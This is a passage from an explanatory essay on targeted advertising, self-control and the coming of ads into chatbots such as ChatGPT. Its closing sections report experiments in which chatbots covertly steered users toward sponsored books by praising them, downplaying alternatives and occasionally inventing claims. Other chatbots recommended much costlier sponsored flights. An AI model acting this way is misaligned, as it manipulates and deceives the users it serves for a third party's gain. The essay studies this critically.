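The effort of resisting temptation can also affect what a seller offers. In *Nonlinear Pricing with Self-Control Preferences*, Esteban, Miyagawa and Shum (2004) consider a shop with no competitors, whose customers stay away if they expect resisting temptation to be too hard. If better, more expensive goods tempt all the customers, the shop earns most by selling a single item, because it can then charge them for sparing them the effort of resisting. An ad on Ruth's phone reaches her even if she stays out of the shop,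 so the bakery has less reason to spare her that effort.

### Weighing value against pull

Ruth did order the croissants in the end. Anwar and colleagues propose a simple rule for when this happens. They call the value an item has by the user's own lights its enrichment, and weigh it against the item's temptation. The user picks the option with the highest score:

choice score = *w* × enrichment + (1 − *w*) × temptation

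Here *w* is the weight she puts on enrichment, between 0 and 1. Take the same salad and pastry, and suppose Ruth's weight is 0.3. The pastry scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.6, and the salad scores 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1. She chooses the pastry and gets an enrichment of 1 when she could have had 9. She would switch to the salad if her weight rose above about 0.47. (Gul and Pesendorfer count value and pull equally, which amounts to a weight of 0.5, so in their version she holds out.)

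An extra suggestion can therefore do harm. In a traditional recommendation system, an unwanted item at worst wastes a moment of the user's time. Here, adding the pastry to a page that offered only salad reduces Ruth's enrichment by 8 units. But if she does resist the pastry, she loses nothing, so Anwar and colleagues' measure leaves out the effort of resisting temptation, which is central to Gul and Pesendorfer's.

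Anwar and colleagues also assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. If Ruth gives enrichment a weight of 0.75 when she looks back on Friday, she rates the salad at 7.25 and the pastry at 3. Her ratings then rank the two foods in the opposite order from her purchases. Some of the pastry's pull still counts in her rating, so neither her purchases nor her ratings measure enrichment alone.

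People's choices also depend on the alternatives. One member of the team ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. Similarly, a system can learn from Ruth's ten o'clock order what she chose on a tired evening at home, but she might choose differently at a friend's house.

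The researchers designed the rule for services such as YouTube and Netflix, where choosing one video means passing over others. It should fit a food ad reasonably well, because Ruth has to decide whether to order. But the researchers chose the typical weights in their simulations themselves, and the recommendation system they built on the rule has been tested only on simulated choices, some based on real film ratings.

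### Asking people about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking system chose for people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the system would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

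Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking system kept people on the platform for longer. The tweets it chose also matched users' stated preferences slightly better than a list in date order did, by 0.06 standard deviations overall. But the political tweets it chose matched them worse, by 0.18 standard deviations, and were much angrier. So engagement and stated preferences roughly agreed for most tweets, and the clearest conflict was over politics.

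The researchers then rebuilt each person's feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had rated highest. The new feed was happier and less angry in tone. It also contained less political hostility, mainly because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So people's stated preferences can have faults too, although choosing from only about twenty tweets limited how much the feed could improve.

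The study excluded promoted tweets, so it is evidence about content, not ads. Its measure of what people wanted was also narrower than a goal like Ruth's. A person can honestly say she wants more tweets like this one while meaning to spend less time on Twitter.

### Could Ruth be choosing wisely?

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave a very different account of habits in their 1988 theory of rational addiction. In it, consuming something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and she takes this into account when she decides. Ruth may foresee that tonight's croissants will make next Thursday's harder to refuse, and still judge the habit worth having. When she complains on Friday, she may be wishing she had never acquired the taste, even though croissants are her best choice now that she has it. If so, her orders are a better guide to what she wants than her resolutions, and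 the ad benefits her.

The theory predicts that someone who knows a habit is about to become more expensive will start cutting down early, to have less of a habit by the time the price rises. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with about 2,000 American adults in 2020 (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). A phone app recorded the participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that, starting in three weeks, they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use.

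During the three weeks of payments, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. Its use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that a habit had weakened. But people hardly cut down before the payments started. Their early response was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for people who take full account of their habits, and it may have been zero. Yet participants correctly predicted that the effect would outlast the payments, so they seem to have understood the habit without acting on that knowledge.

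The researchers also let some randomly chosen participants set daily limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. A person who always followed her own plans would have no use for this feature, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. Average use in the group offered the feature fell by 22 minutes a day, and people were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to it.

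From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than the 22 minutes because each day's overuse also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on their model's assumptions and comes from volunteers they recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads early in the pandemic. Their surveys also guided people through setting limits, so the feature alone would probably have had less effect. The experiment measured time on apps, not responses to ads, but it is strong evidence that some of what people do on their phones is not what they would choose on reflection.

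Rational addiction may still describe some people fairly well. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief by the same economists on the same experiment, reports that about 42% of participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Time spent is probably a decent guide to what people want if they have little excess use, but a poor one if they overuse their phones by an hour and a half a day.

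People can also use something more than they would like and still be glad to have it. According to the brief, overuse costs American social media users a total of roughly $20 billion a year, while estimates of the annual benefit to users from individual platforms range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Ruth could reasonably want to keep using Instagram but stop seeing the croissant ads.

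Allcott and colleagues suggest separating addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether users would choose them in advance. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so usage figures can't distinguish them. For an ad, this would mean asking Ruth on Wednesday whether she wants to see a croissant ad at ten o'clock on Thursday. She might say no and still click on it when it appears.

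## What is known about the effects of such advertising on people?

Only an experiment can show how much an ad like Ruth's changes what people buy, but most research on harm from targeted ads consists of interviews, surveys and counts of which ads reach whom. Controlled experiments have mostly measured sales, without recording whether the buyers were trying to abstain.

### Diet ads for people who want to stop dieting

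Some people have the opposite problem to Ruth's. After an eating disorder or years of dieting, they want to stop counting calories but keep seeing ads for weight-loss plans. For *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed 21 adults with such histories. Most came from Reddit communities about Intuitive Eating, an approach in which people learn to follow their hunger instead of a diet.

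The researchers blame three features of targeted advertising. The first is that personal data lasts. A 25-year-old whose eating disorder had taken hold at 15 felt that advertisers were still targeting her younger self, and found it almost insulting that this still worked. The second is a crude idea of relevance. Intuitive Eating rejects dieting, but people who followed accounts about it thought this was why they saw diet ads. One interviewee who looked up stretching got ads for yoga to shrink her stomach. The third is the use of designs that draw people in, such as quizzes. One woman, who had taken up intermittent fasting after such a quiz, remembered a question in the quiz about when she had last been at her ideal weight. She never had been, and the question made her feel ashamed.

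The most serious account came from a woman who saw a targeted ad for rapid weight-loss pills when she was too young to buy them. An older friend bought them for her, and she had a bad physical reaction. Others described anxiety about food, or said that exercise ads made it harder to know whether they felt like exercising. Hiding the ads helped little, because similar ones replaced them. One woman reported every weight-loss ad as offensive and thought she saw fewer afterwards.

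These interviews show how the ads can hurt people, but not how many people they hurt. Gak and colleagues recruited from groups that already criticised diet advertising, because people may not notice a small harm that happens every day, but this also favoured people ready to blame the ads. The interviewees could only guess why they had received the ads. The researchers say they don't see the relationship between disordered eating and the ads as causal, though they argue that the ads harm people by exploiting existing vulnerabilities. The story of the pills is more specific, since it links an ad to a purchase and an injury, but a girl who wanted such pills might have found them without the ad.

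One interviewee described a "snowball effect" that grew until she was convinced she had to act on what the ads showed her. Gak and colleagues call this gradual damage "slow violence", a term from the literary scholar Rob Nixon. If they are right, anyone who looks at one ad at a time will miss much of the harm.

### What a diet quiz does with the answers

In 2021, the campaign group Privacy International took the online quizzes of three companies, BetterMe, Noom and VShred, for its report *An unhealthy diet of targeted ads*. BetterMe offered the testers a plan even when they entered a height of 160 cm and a fatally low target weight of 30 kg. The plan was the same whatever they entered, except for the current and target weights. Noom refused very low target weights. VShred used the answers to calculate a daily calorie allowance, but offered everyone the same $57 package of books and digital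 content, with men on the covers for men and women on the covers for women.

BetterMe replied that customers' answers do affect what they finally receive, such as a suggested calorie intake or a vegetarian menu. When Privacy International repeated the test that September, the site showed a warning about dangerously low targets but still let users continue.

When Noom's quiz asked what triggered the urge to snack, the tester chose "Food Around Me". The site sent this answer, along with others about diabetes and antibiotics, to FullStory, a company that analyses how people use websites. VShred put people's answers in the web address of the results page, where Google, Facebook and Pinterest could read them. Someone in Ruth's position could therefore reveal both her goal and the situations in which she is most likely to abandon it. The test didn't show whether anyone used these answers to choose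 ads, or what happened to customers.

### Who sees the worst ads

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, recorded the ads that 132 American Facebook users saw on their computers over three months. The team sorted 32,587 of these ads by hand and asked participants each month whether they disliked ads they had seen. Participants disliked 29% of ordinary ads, but 44% to 50% of the ads in each of four other groups: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads for things that Facebook appears to ban, and ads on subjects it restricts, such as loans, weight loss, alcohol and gambling.

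These "problematic" ads made up 12% of the ads participants saw on average, but some people saw more than three times as many as the typical participant. Thirty-six of the 132 participants accounted for 80% of the times a deceptive ad appeared. The share of problematic ads was about 5 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones.

Part of this pattern arose because advertisers often chose older audiences for clickbait and deceptive ads. But about a fifth of all the ads had no targeting, so any adult in the United States could be shown them. Among those ads, the gap between older and younger people was nearly 8 points. Ali and colleagues conclude that Facebook's delivery system caused at least some of the difference. They couldn't see advertisers' budgets, and they didn't record what people saw on their phones.

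Ads for alcohol, gambling and weight loss were in a group that made up 2% of the sample. The researchers found no significant differences by age, sex or ethnicity in who saw this group of ads, and they didn't ask whether anyone was trying to drink or bet less. Up to a quarter of these ads used lookalike audiences, in which Facebook looks for people who resemble those on an advertiser's list. If a betting firm's list includes people who can't stop betting, Facebook may find more people like them.

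### "What does YouTube know that I don't?!"

An ad can also upset people because they know a system chose it for them. For *Algorithmic Self-Diagnosis from Targeted Ads*, Schoenebeck, Goray and Gunal (2025) surveyed 1,003 American adults in early 2023. Each person rated how comfortable they would be with websites targeting them with ads on ten topics, drawn at random from a list of 28. People who were uncomfortable with a topic explained why. The researchers also spent a year reading what people wrote on social media about such ads.

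Some people took ads as evidence of a problem in their own lives. Ads for infertility treatment made them wonder whether something was wrong with them, and ads for divorce lawyers made them wonder what their husband or wife had been searching for. One person asked, "What does YouTube know that I don't?!" Another worried that Google might have detected infertility before they had. A fertility clinic's ad may appear only because the viewer has turned 30, but the viewer has no easy way to check.

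Ads for alcohol, drugs and gambling didn't produce this reaction. Schoenebeck and colleagues suggest that people with one of these problems may already know about it. Ruth, too, probably knows about her problem before she sees a picture of a croissant.

The survey asked people to imagine being targeted, so many of the answers are predictions of how they would feel. Only people who disliked a topic had to explain why, and the researchers didn't try to measure how common the reaction was. Wondering whether one is ill also isn't always harmful. Schoenebeck and colleagues point out that people sometimes recognise a condition in themselves long before a doctor does. An ad for depression treatment could frighten one person needlessly and prompt another to get help.

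### Teenagers who feel "worthless"

In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a 23-page document that Facebook had prepared for a bank. According to the newspaper, as quoted by Ponsford in *Duopoly*, Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and online activity to work out when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the article's premise misleading in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017). It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the research used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had ever used it to target ads. It also admitted that the research hadn't gone through its normal review.

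Sarah Wynn-Williams, who joined Facebook in 2011 and later became a whistleblower, told the US Senate in 2025 that if a teenage girl deleted a selfie, the company could alert advertisers, who would then show her beauty products. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to India TV (2025).

Wynn-Williams (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, added that emotional targeting "was widespread throughout my years at Meta". She cited the company's 2016 marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application for working out people's personalities from their messages. Neither proves her allegation, because companies apply for patents on things they never use, and advice on making emotional ads is different from a system for finding unhappy teenagers.

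Some internal messages are harder for Meta to explain. Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee to Mark Zuckerberg, describes an exchange about the newspaper's story. Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people based on insecurity or how they felt. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately."

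Sherman's answer is compatible with Facebook's public statement. Facebook might have offered advertisers no option labelled "insecure teenagers", while its prediction system learned that people who did certain things, such as deleting a photo, were more likely to buy make-up. Its staff would then have found it hard to rule out targeting by mood. But this is only one possible reading of a short exchange, and Wynn-Williams makes a much stronger allegation, that Meta identified these teenagers and sold access to them.

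Senators later obtained a draft presentation about a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24. According to *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), a release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the study looked at which emotional triggers led young people to spread brands' content, and was intended partly for brands and advertising agencies. The senators say this appears to contradict the 2017 statement. The study shows that Facebook researched teenagers' emotions for commercial purposes, but it was a survey, not a tool for targeting them.

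The senators said that by September 2025 Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the messages. It had sent some research that was already public and pointed to a policy it had changed after the 2017 story. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained in March that the company still hadn't answered fully, and Grassley (2026) repeated the complaint on 29 July. Even if Meta fully explained how it targeted teenagers, we might still not know how the ads affected them.

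### Trials with food, alcohol and betting

Laboratory experiments can test whether an ad makes people eat or drink more, because researchers randomly assign who sees it. In *Advertising as a Cue to Consume* (2016), Emma Boyland and colleagues pooled experiments on ads for unhealthy food and drink. Children ate more after seeing the ads, but adults on average did not. In a review published the same year, Kaidy Stautz and colleagues found that people drank slightly more alcohol immediately after watching alcohol ads than after watching other ads.

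The result for adults counts against the simple explanation that Ruth reaches for pastry because she sees it in an ad. But the experimenters chose the ads and put food in front of everyone, whereas Ruth's ad reached her at an hour when she had given in before and came with an order button.

A gambling trial published in 2025 by researchers in Australia comes closer to her situation. They asked a randomly chosen group of sports and racing bettors to opt out of the emails, texts and app notifications that betting firms sent them. Over the next two weeks, those who opted out bet less often, spent less and reported fewer harms than those who kept receiving the messages. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an interview. However, the trial covered people who were still betting, and it tested messages sent directly to customers rather than ads that a platform picks by auction.

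None of these experiments tested ads that a system had chosen for people trying to abstain. Individual histories, such as that of the recovering gambler who took Sky Betting to court, describe that situation, but they can't show what the person would have done without the marketing.

### How much ads change what people buy

Large field experiments usually find that online ads have small effects. For *Online Ads and Offline Sales* (2014), Randall Lewis and David Reiley ran an experiment on Yahoo with 1.6 million customers of an American retailer. The ads raised purchases by about 5%. More than three quarters of the increase came from people who never clicked on an ad.

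Clicks can also make an ad look more effective than it is. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested this at eBay in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). When eBay stopped buying ads that appeared in searches for its own name, almost everyone who would have clicked on the ad reached the site through an ordinary link instead. Ads on other searches did bring in new and occasional customers. But eBay spent most of its ad money on regular customers who would have come anyway, and on average the ads lost money.

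It is hard to tell whether an ad has paid for itself. Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 experiments, most of which reached millions of people, for *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015). People's spending varies so much that the typical estimate of an advertiser's return had a margin of uncertainty more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser might learn only that its return was somewhere between a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

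Tim Hwang, a former Google employee, argues in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that the digital advertising market depends on an exaggerated belief in what its ads can do. If he is right, critics who fear these ads have accepted the industry's own exaggerated claims, and the platform takes credit for croissants that Ruth orders because she likes them.

One answer to Hwang is that ads work better when they fit the viewer. Sandra Matz and colleagues tested this in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). They used Facebook likes to identify people who were probably outgoing or reserved. In one experiment, women saw a beauty retailer's ads, written for one type or the other, and were about one and a half times as likely to buy when the ad matched their type. The relative difference is large, but the campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to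 only 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 people.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Matz and colleagues hadn't controlled who saw which ad. Matz's team chose the groups, but within each group Facebook's system directed each version to the people it predicted were most likely to respond. If the matching ad reached keener shoppers than the other one, it would have sold more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. The objection is still serious, because Ali and colleagues later found that even ads open to every American adult reached some groups more than others. Even if matching ads to personality does make them more effective, that wouldn't show that ads can exploit a weak moment, which is what Ruth complains of.

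### A small average and a vulnerable few

Critics of advertising have another reply to Hwang. An ad could have almost no effect on most people and a large effect on a few, and the average would still look small. To see how far this argument goes, suppose a delivery firm shows pastry ads to 100,000 people for a month and compares them with 100,000 similar people who see none. In each group, 1,000 people are trying to give up sugar. The ads bring in 600 extra orders, an increase of 3%. Here are two ways in which that could happen, using invented figures:

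| | Orders without ads | Extra orders if the effect is even | Extra orders if it is concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,000 other people | 19,800 | 594 | 200 |
| 1,000 people giving up sugar | 200 | 6 | 400 |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 600 | 600 |

If the ads increase everyone's orders by the same percentage, 1,000 dieters place six extra orders. If the effect is concentrated among dieters, they order three times as often as they would have without the ads, while everyone else orders about 1% more. The firm sees a 3% increase in total orders in both cases.

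So a small average effect doesn't prove that the ads are harmless to people like Ruth, but it does limit how much harm they can be doing. Unless the ads put some people off ordering, the 1,000 dieters can't account for more than 600 extra orders between them. The average is also no evidence that the effect is concentrated.

Other evidence partly supports the critics. eBay's ads affected some customers far more than others, but those who responded were new or occasional shoppers, who may only have needed reminding that eBay existed. Allcott and colleagues' estimates for phone use are more relevant, because they suggest that self-control problems are severe for a minority and slight for many others. However, people with the strongest habits may also be the most likely to order without any ad.

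The firm could settle the matter by asking people about their goals before the experiment began. It could then compare the 1,000 dieters who saw the ads with the 1,000 who didn't, and would easily detect an increase from 200 orders to 600.

### What people gain from ads

Ads also lead people to things they are glad to find. Ruth might enjoy the evening cookery class but never hear of it without an ad. More than two thirds of the ads in Ali and colleagues' sample were for everyday products, services and events, and others offered jobs, courses or scholarships. The financial ads ranged from expensive loans to useful savings accounts, so a rule that removed them all would keep some people from finding a good account.

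Small firms benefit as well, because targeting lets them reach likely customers without paying to reach everybody. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2022), Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that, without data on what people do outside Meta's services, the typical cost to Meta's advertisers of winning a new customer would rise by roughly a third. Advertising also pays for services such as Instagram, which Ruth uses for free.

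For years, Facebook has shown no ads to a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, used this group to test how much people mind ads. They offered 53,166 users, with and without ads, real money to give up Facebook for a time. The typical user wanted about $32 a month, with no significant difference between the two groups. The experiment was large enough to rule out ads lowering Facebook's value to the typical user by more than about 10%. Either people hardly mind the ads, or what they dislike about them is roughly balanced by what they gain.

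This is the best evidence that ads don't spoil Facebook for most of its users, and anyone arguing for restricting them has to address it. It is much weaker evidence about Ruth, because a typical value would barely change if ads seriously harmed one user in a hundred. The researchers also measured how much people wanted to keep Facebook, and someone can regret an evening of eating croissants and still want to keep it just as much.

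## What changes when the adviser itself carries advertising?

Ruth never told Instagram about her diet, but she told a chatbot when she asked it for a week of meals without added sugar. If that chatbot carries ads, the company choosing the ads already knows her stated goal.

Many people tell chatbots about their health and emotional problems. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten wrote in April 2026 that about a tenth of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users turned to it for emotional support. More than a million talked to it about problems such as depression, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. Respondents to the survey *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use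 of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* most often asked about beauty products, vitamins and dietary supplements, all of which companies want to sell.

People also expect advice in return. *Emerging shadow health systems*, a paper on health chatbots, warns that users may treat confident, personalised answers as clinical advice even when the company says the chatbot doesn't provide it. An ad that works against Ruth's goal is therefore harder to excuse in a chatbot than on Instagram.

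### An ad beside the answer or inside it

A dietitian who lets a bakery hang a poster in her waiting room can still give the same advice, though her patients may think the poster in poor taste. If the bakery pays her to bring up its croissants during the consultation, her patients can no longer tell which of her suggestions are for their benefit. A chatbot company can likewise sell adverts alongside the chatbot's answers, sponsored recommendations within them, or both. A sponsored recommendation is a suggestion by a search engine, shop or chatbot that someone has paid for.

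On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to show ads in ChatGPT, and the first tests were running by early February, according to the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate. Adults on the free and cheapest paid plans see the ads. Free users can opt out in return for fewer messages a day, and people on the more expensive plans see none.

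OpenAI chooses ads by comparing what advertisers have submitted with the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and the ads they have responded to. If several ads fit, the most relevant one comes first. In the company's example, which is close to Ruth's case, someone researching recipes may see ads for meal kits or grocery delivery. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, so a bakery would not learn that Ruth is on a diet. The system deciding whether to show her the bakery's ad could still use that fact.

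If a user asks the adviser for help giving up croissants, it might use that information well, by showing her an ad for a meal kit without added sugar. But an ad can be relevant to the conversation and still conflict with what she wants from it, as an ad for croissants would.

An ad can also benefit from an answer that is kept independent of it. OpenAI points out that people often use ChatGPT while comparing options or working towards a decision, and argues that ads can help them at such moments. They can help someone choosing a tent, but for someone struggling to keep a resolution, these are also the moments when a tempting ad is most likely to work.

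### From a ban on health topics to a list of exceptions

When the test began on 9 February, OpenAI said ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. In March it published its first full set of ad rules. In April it stopped blocking ads by default where people asked for medical, legal or financial advice, according to the list of changes in OpenAI's *Ad policies*. It still barred ads from sensitive conversations. In July it clarified which health and financial products advertisers could promote, and on 20 November it issued the current version of the rules, which gives more detail on where ads may appear.

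Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported in August that OpenAI had relaxed its ban on ads near sensitive or regulated topics. The ban still appeared in OpenAI's February announcement, even though the company had updated the page three times.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February and explained why in *The New York Times*. She feared that advertising revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules later, as she believed had happened at Facebook. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first ads to follow the company's principles. She also stressed that people had been candid with ChatGPT, including about their medical fears, because they thought it had no hidden agenda. *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (Backholer and Ciriello, 2026) also cites how targeted advertising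 reshaped Google and Facebook.

OpenAI loosened the rule on medical advice about two months after Hitzig resigned, which fits her prediction. But this is weak evidence for her explanation, because there were other reasons to change the rule. A ban on ads near all health topics would keep a dentist's ad from someone looking for a dentist. A narrower rule could protect people in distress just as well, as long as the system recognises them.

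The ads have reached health topics. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July. Search Engine Journal reports that ads appeared on 28.69% of responses in the healthcare category, slightly more than the 25.94% across all categories. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were commercial queries, not personal conversations about illness, and SE Ranking didn't publish the list. Ads were sometimes poorly matched to prompts, with about one in seven no closer in topic to its own prompt than to one picked at random.

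### What the current rules mean for Ruth

OpenAI now bars ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. It also bars them where someone is in serious mental distress, grieving, lonely or in severe financial trouble, or where a user has become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) had described a hypothetical case in which ads appeared to a user discussing symptoms of depression with ChatGPT. The current rules bar ads from such conversations, if OpenAI's systems identify them correctly.

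OpenAI also bans all advertising for alcohol, tobacco, gambling, recreational drugs, diet pills and detox programmes. Approved advertisers in the United States may promote dietary supplements, medical tests, health insurance, dental care, hospitals, some cosmetic procedures, and medical devices and apps. OpenAI forbids ads for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions".

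None of these rules refers to a user's stated goals, but some protect those goals anyway. A man who has told ChatGPT that he is giving up drinking will see no beer ads, because nobody may advertise beer there. The ban on detox programmes should also protect Ruth if she is tempted by a "detox" tea.

OpenAI's advertising rules place no limits on sugary food, and a request for recipes isn't a sensitive conversation, so an ad for twenty-minute pastry delivery could appear under a user's sugar-free meal plan. If she mentions that her doctor is worried about her blood sugar, the conversation may become ineligible for ads, although OpenAI notes that a passing reference isn't always enough. She might then ask for brunch ideas in a new chat. OpenAI can use past chats to match ads, but its rules don't specify whether a disclosure in an earlier chat still prevents ads in a later one.

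The exceptions can also work against a user's goals. Casinos may advertise hotel stays and entertainment as long as gambling isn't the focus. If a man who has stopped gambling asks for help planning a weekend in Las Vegas, he could see an ad for a room above a casino. Most visitors would find that ad useful, but the rule allows it to be shown to him too.

Daniel takes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. He asks whether statins can cause aching legs, and adds that he intends to keep taking his. If the system treats this as a conversation about a sensitive condition, he will see no ads. If it treats it as a general medical question, he may see an ad that the February rules would have prevented. OpenAI lets approved advertisers promote supplements and blood tests, but not prescription drugs. A blood test might be what he needs. An ad for a "heart health" supplement might tempt him to stop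 taking the statin, even if the ad makes no false claims. The reviewers check the ad, the advertiser and the setting, but no rule requires them to check whether the ad conflicts with his plan to stay on the drug.

### Paying a chatbot to recommend a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what would happen if a company sold influence over the answer itself. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books that came up to be sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

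One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these groups, the chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books. They warned one of these three groups and labelled the sponsored books, and for another they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

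| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The group's score is the average of these individual scores.

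Switching from search to a chatbot made little difference, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of its answers, since the influence in this experiment came mainly from what the chatbot wrote. It also shows why an advertiser might pay a lot to have the answer itself promote a product.

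Labels had surprisingly little effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to rule out chance, even though these people knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some of the books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the label but didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Ruth can learn from a label beside a book that somebody paid for its place in the list, but not that the lukewarm description of the next book is part of the same promotion.

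The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, tailored the pitch to the reader, and very occasionally made things up. They also added caveats to the other books and wrote much less about them. Conversations were most likely to end with a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives. That is a correlation, since the researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, but it points to a tactic that an ordinary ad can't easily use. The bakery's Instagram ad can make croissants look delicious, but a chatbot working for the bakery could also mention, while planning Ruth's breakfasts, that many people find sugar-free porridge hard to stick to.

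Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and the figure fell to 14.6% when the chatbot concealed its persuasion. Those who did notice bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

Participants showed little regret. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead, and those whom the chatbot had steered were about as likely to keep it as everyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot merely listed sponsored books first. It did not clearly change in the search group.

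Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. But in every group most people preferred a dollar to their book, which cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much about it. Only about a third had kept their book in the first place, so a fall of 5 points means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

Another reason to expect little regret is that the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were as likely to suit a reader as any other book the system found. Readers also hadn't stated any goal that the sponsored books would defeat. If the chatbot talked a reader into one decent thriller over another, the reader lost almost nothing, whereas Ruth loses something she cares about when she orders croissants. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice between similar options. It didn't test whether a chatbot can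 talk people out of a resolution, which might be harder because they would have a reason to resist.

### Expensive flights and payday loans

*Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a company asks them to favour its sponsors but leaves them some discretion, whereas Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues gave 23 models the role of assistant on a flight-booking site and instructed them, for example, to prioritise flights from certain airlines. A customer then asked for a same-day flight from New York to Mumbai. The model could suggest a flight for $500 to $699 or a sponsor's broadly similar flight for $1,200 to $1,500.

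Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers with well-paid jobs, such as surgeons, and to 49% of those with lower-paid jobs, such as fast-food workers. Income may not explain all of this difference, because the researchers also gave the better-off customers more leisurely reasons to travel, such as a concert, and the others more urgent ones, such as a family problem.

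The instructions left the models free to suggest the cheaper flight, and few people would be happy with an assistant that cost them at least $500 more for much the same journey. That counts against the models, even though they were working for a booking site that had asked them to favour its partners, the customer hadn't asked for the cheapest flight, and a human sales assistant would probably have done the same.

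To see what moved the models, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the site's commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price. They then fitted an equation, which in simplified form is:

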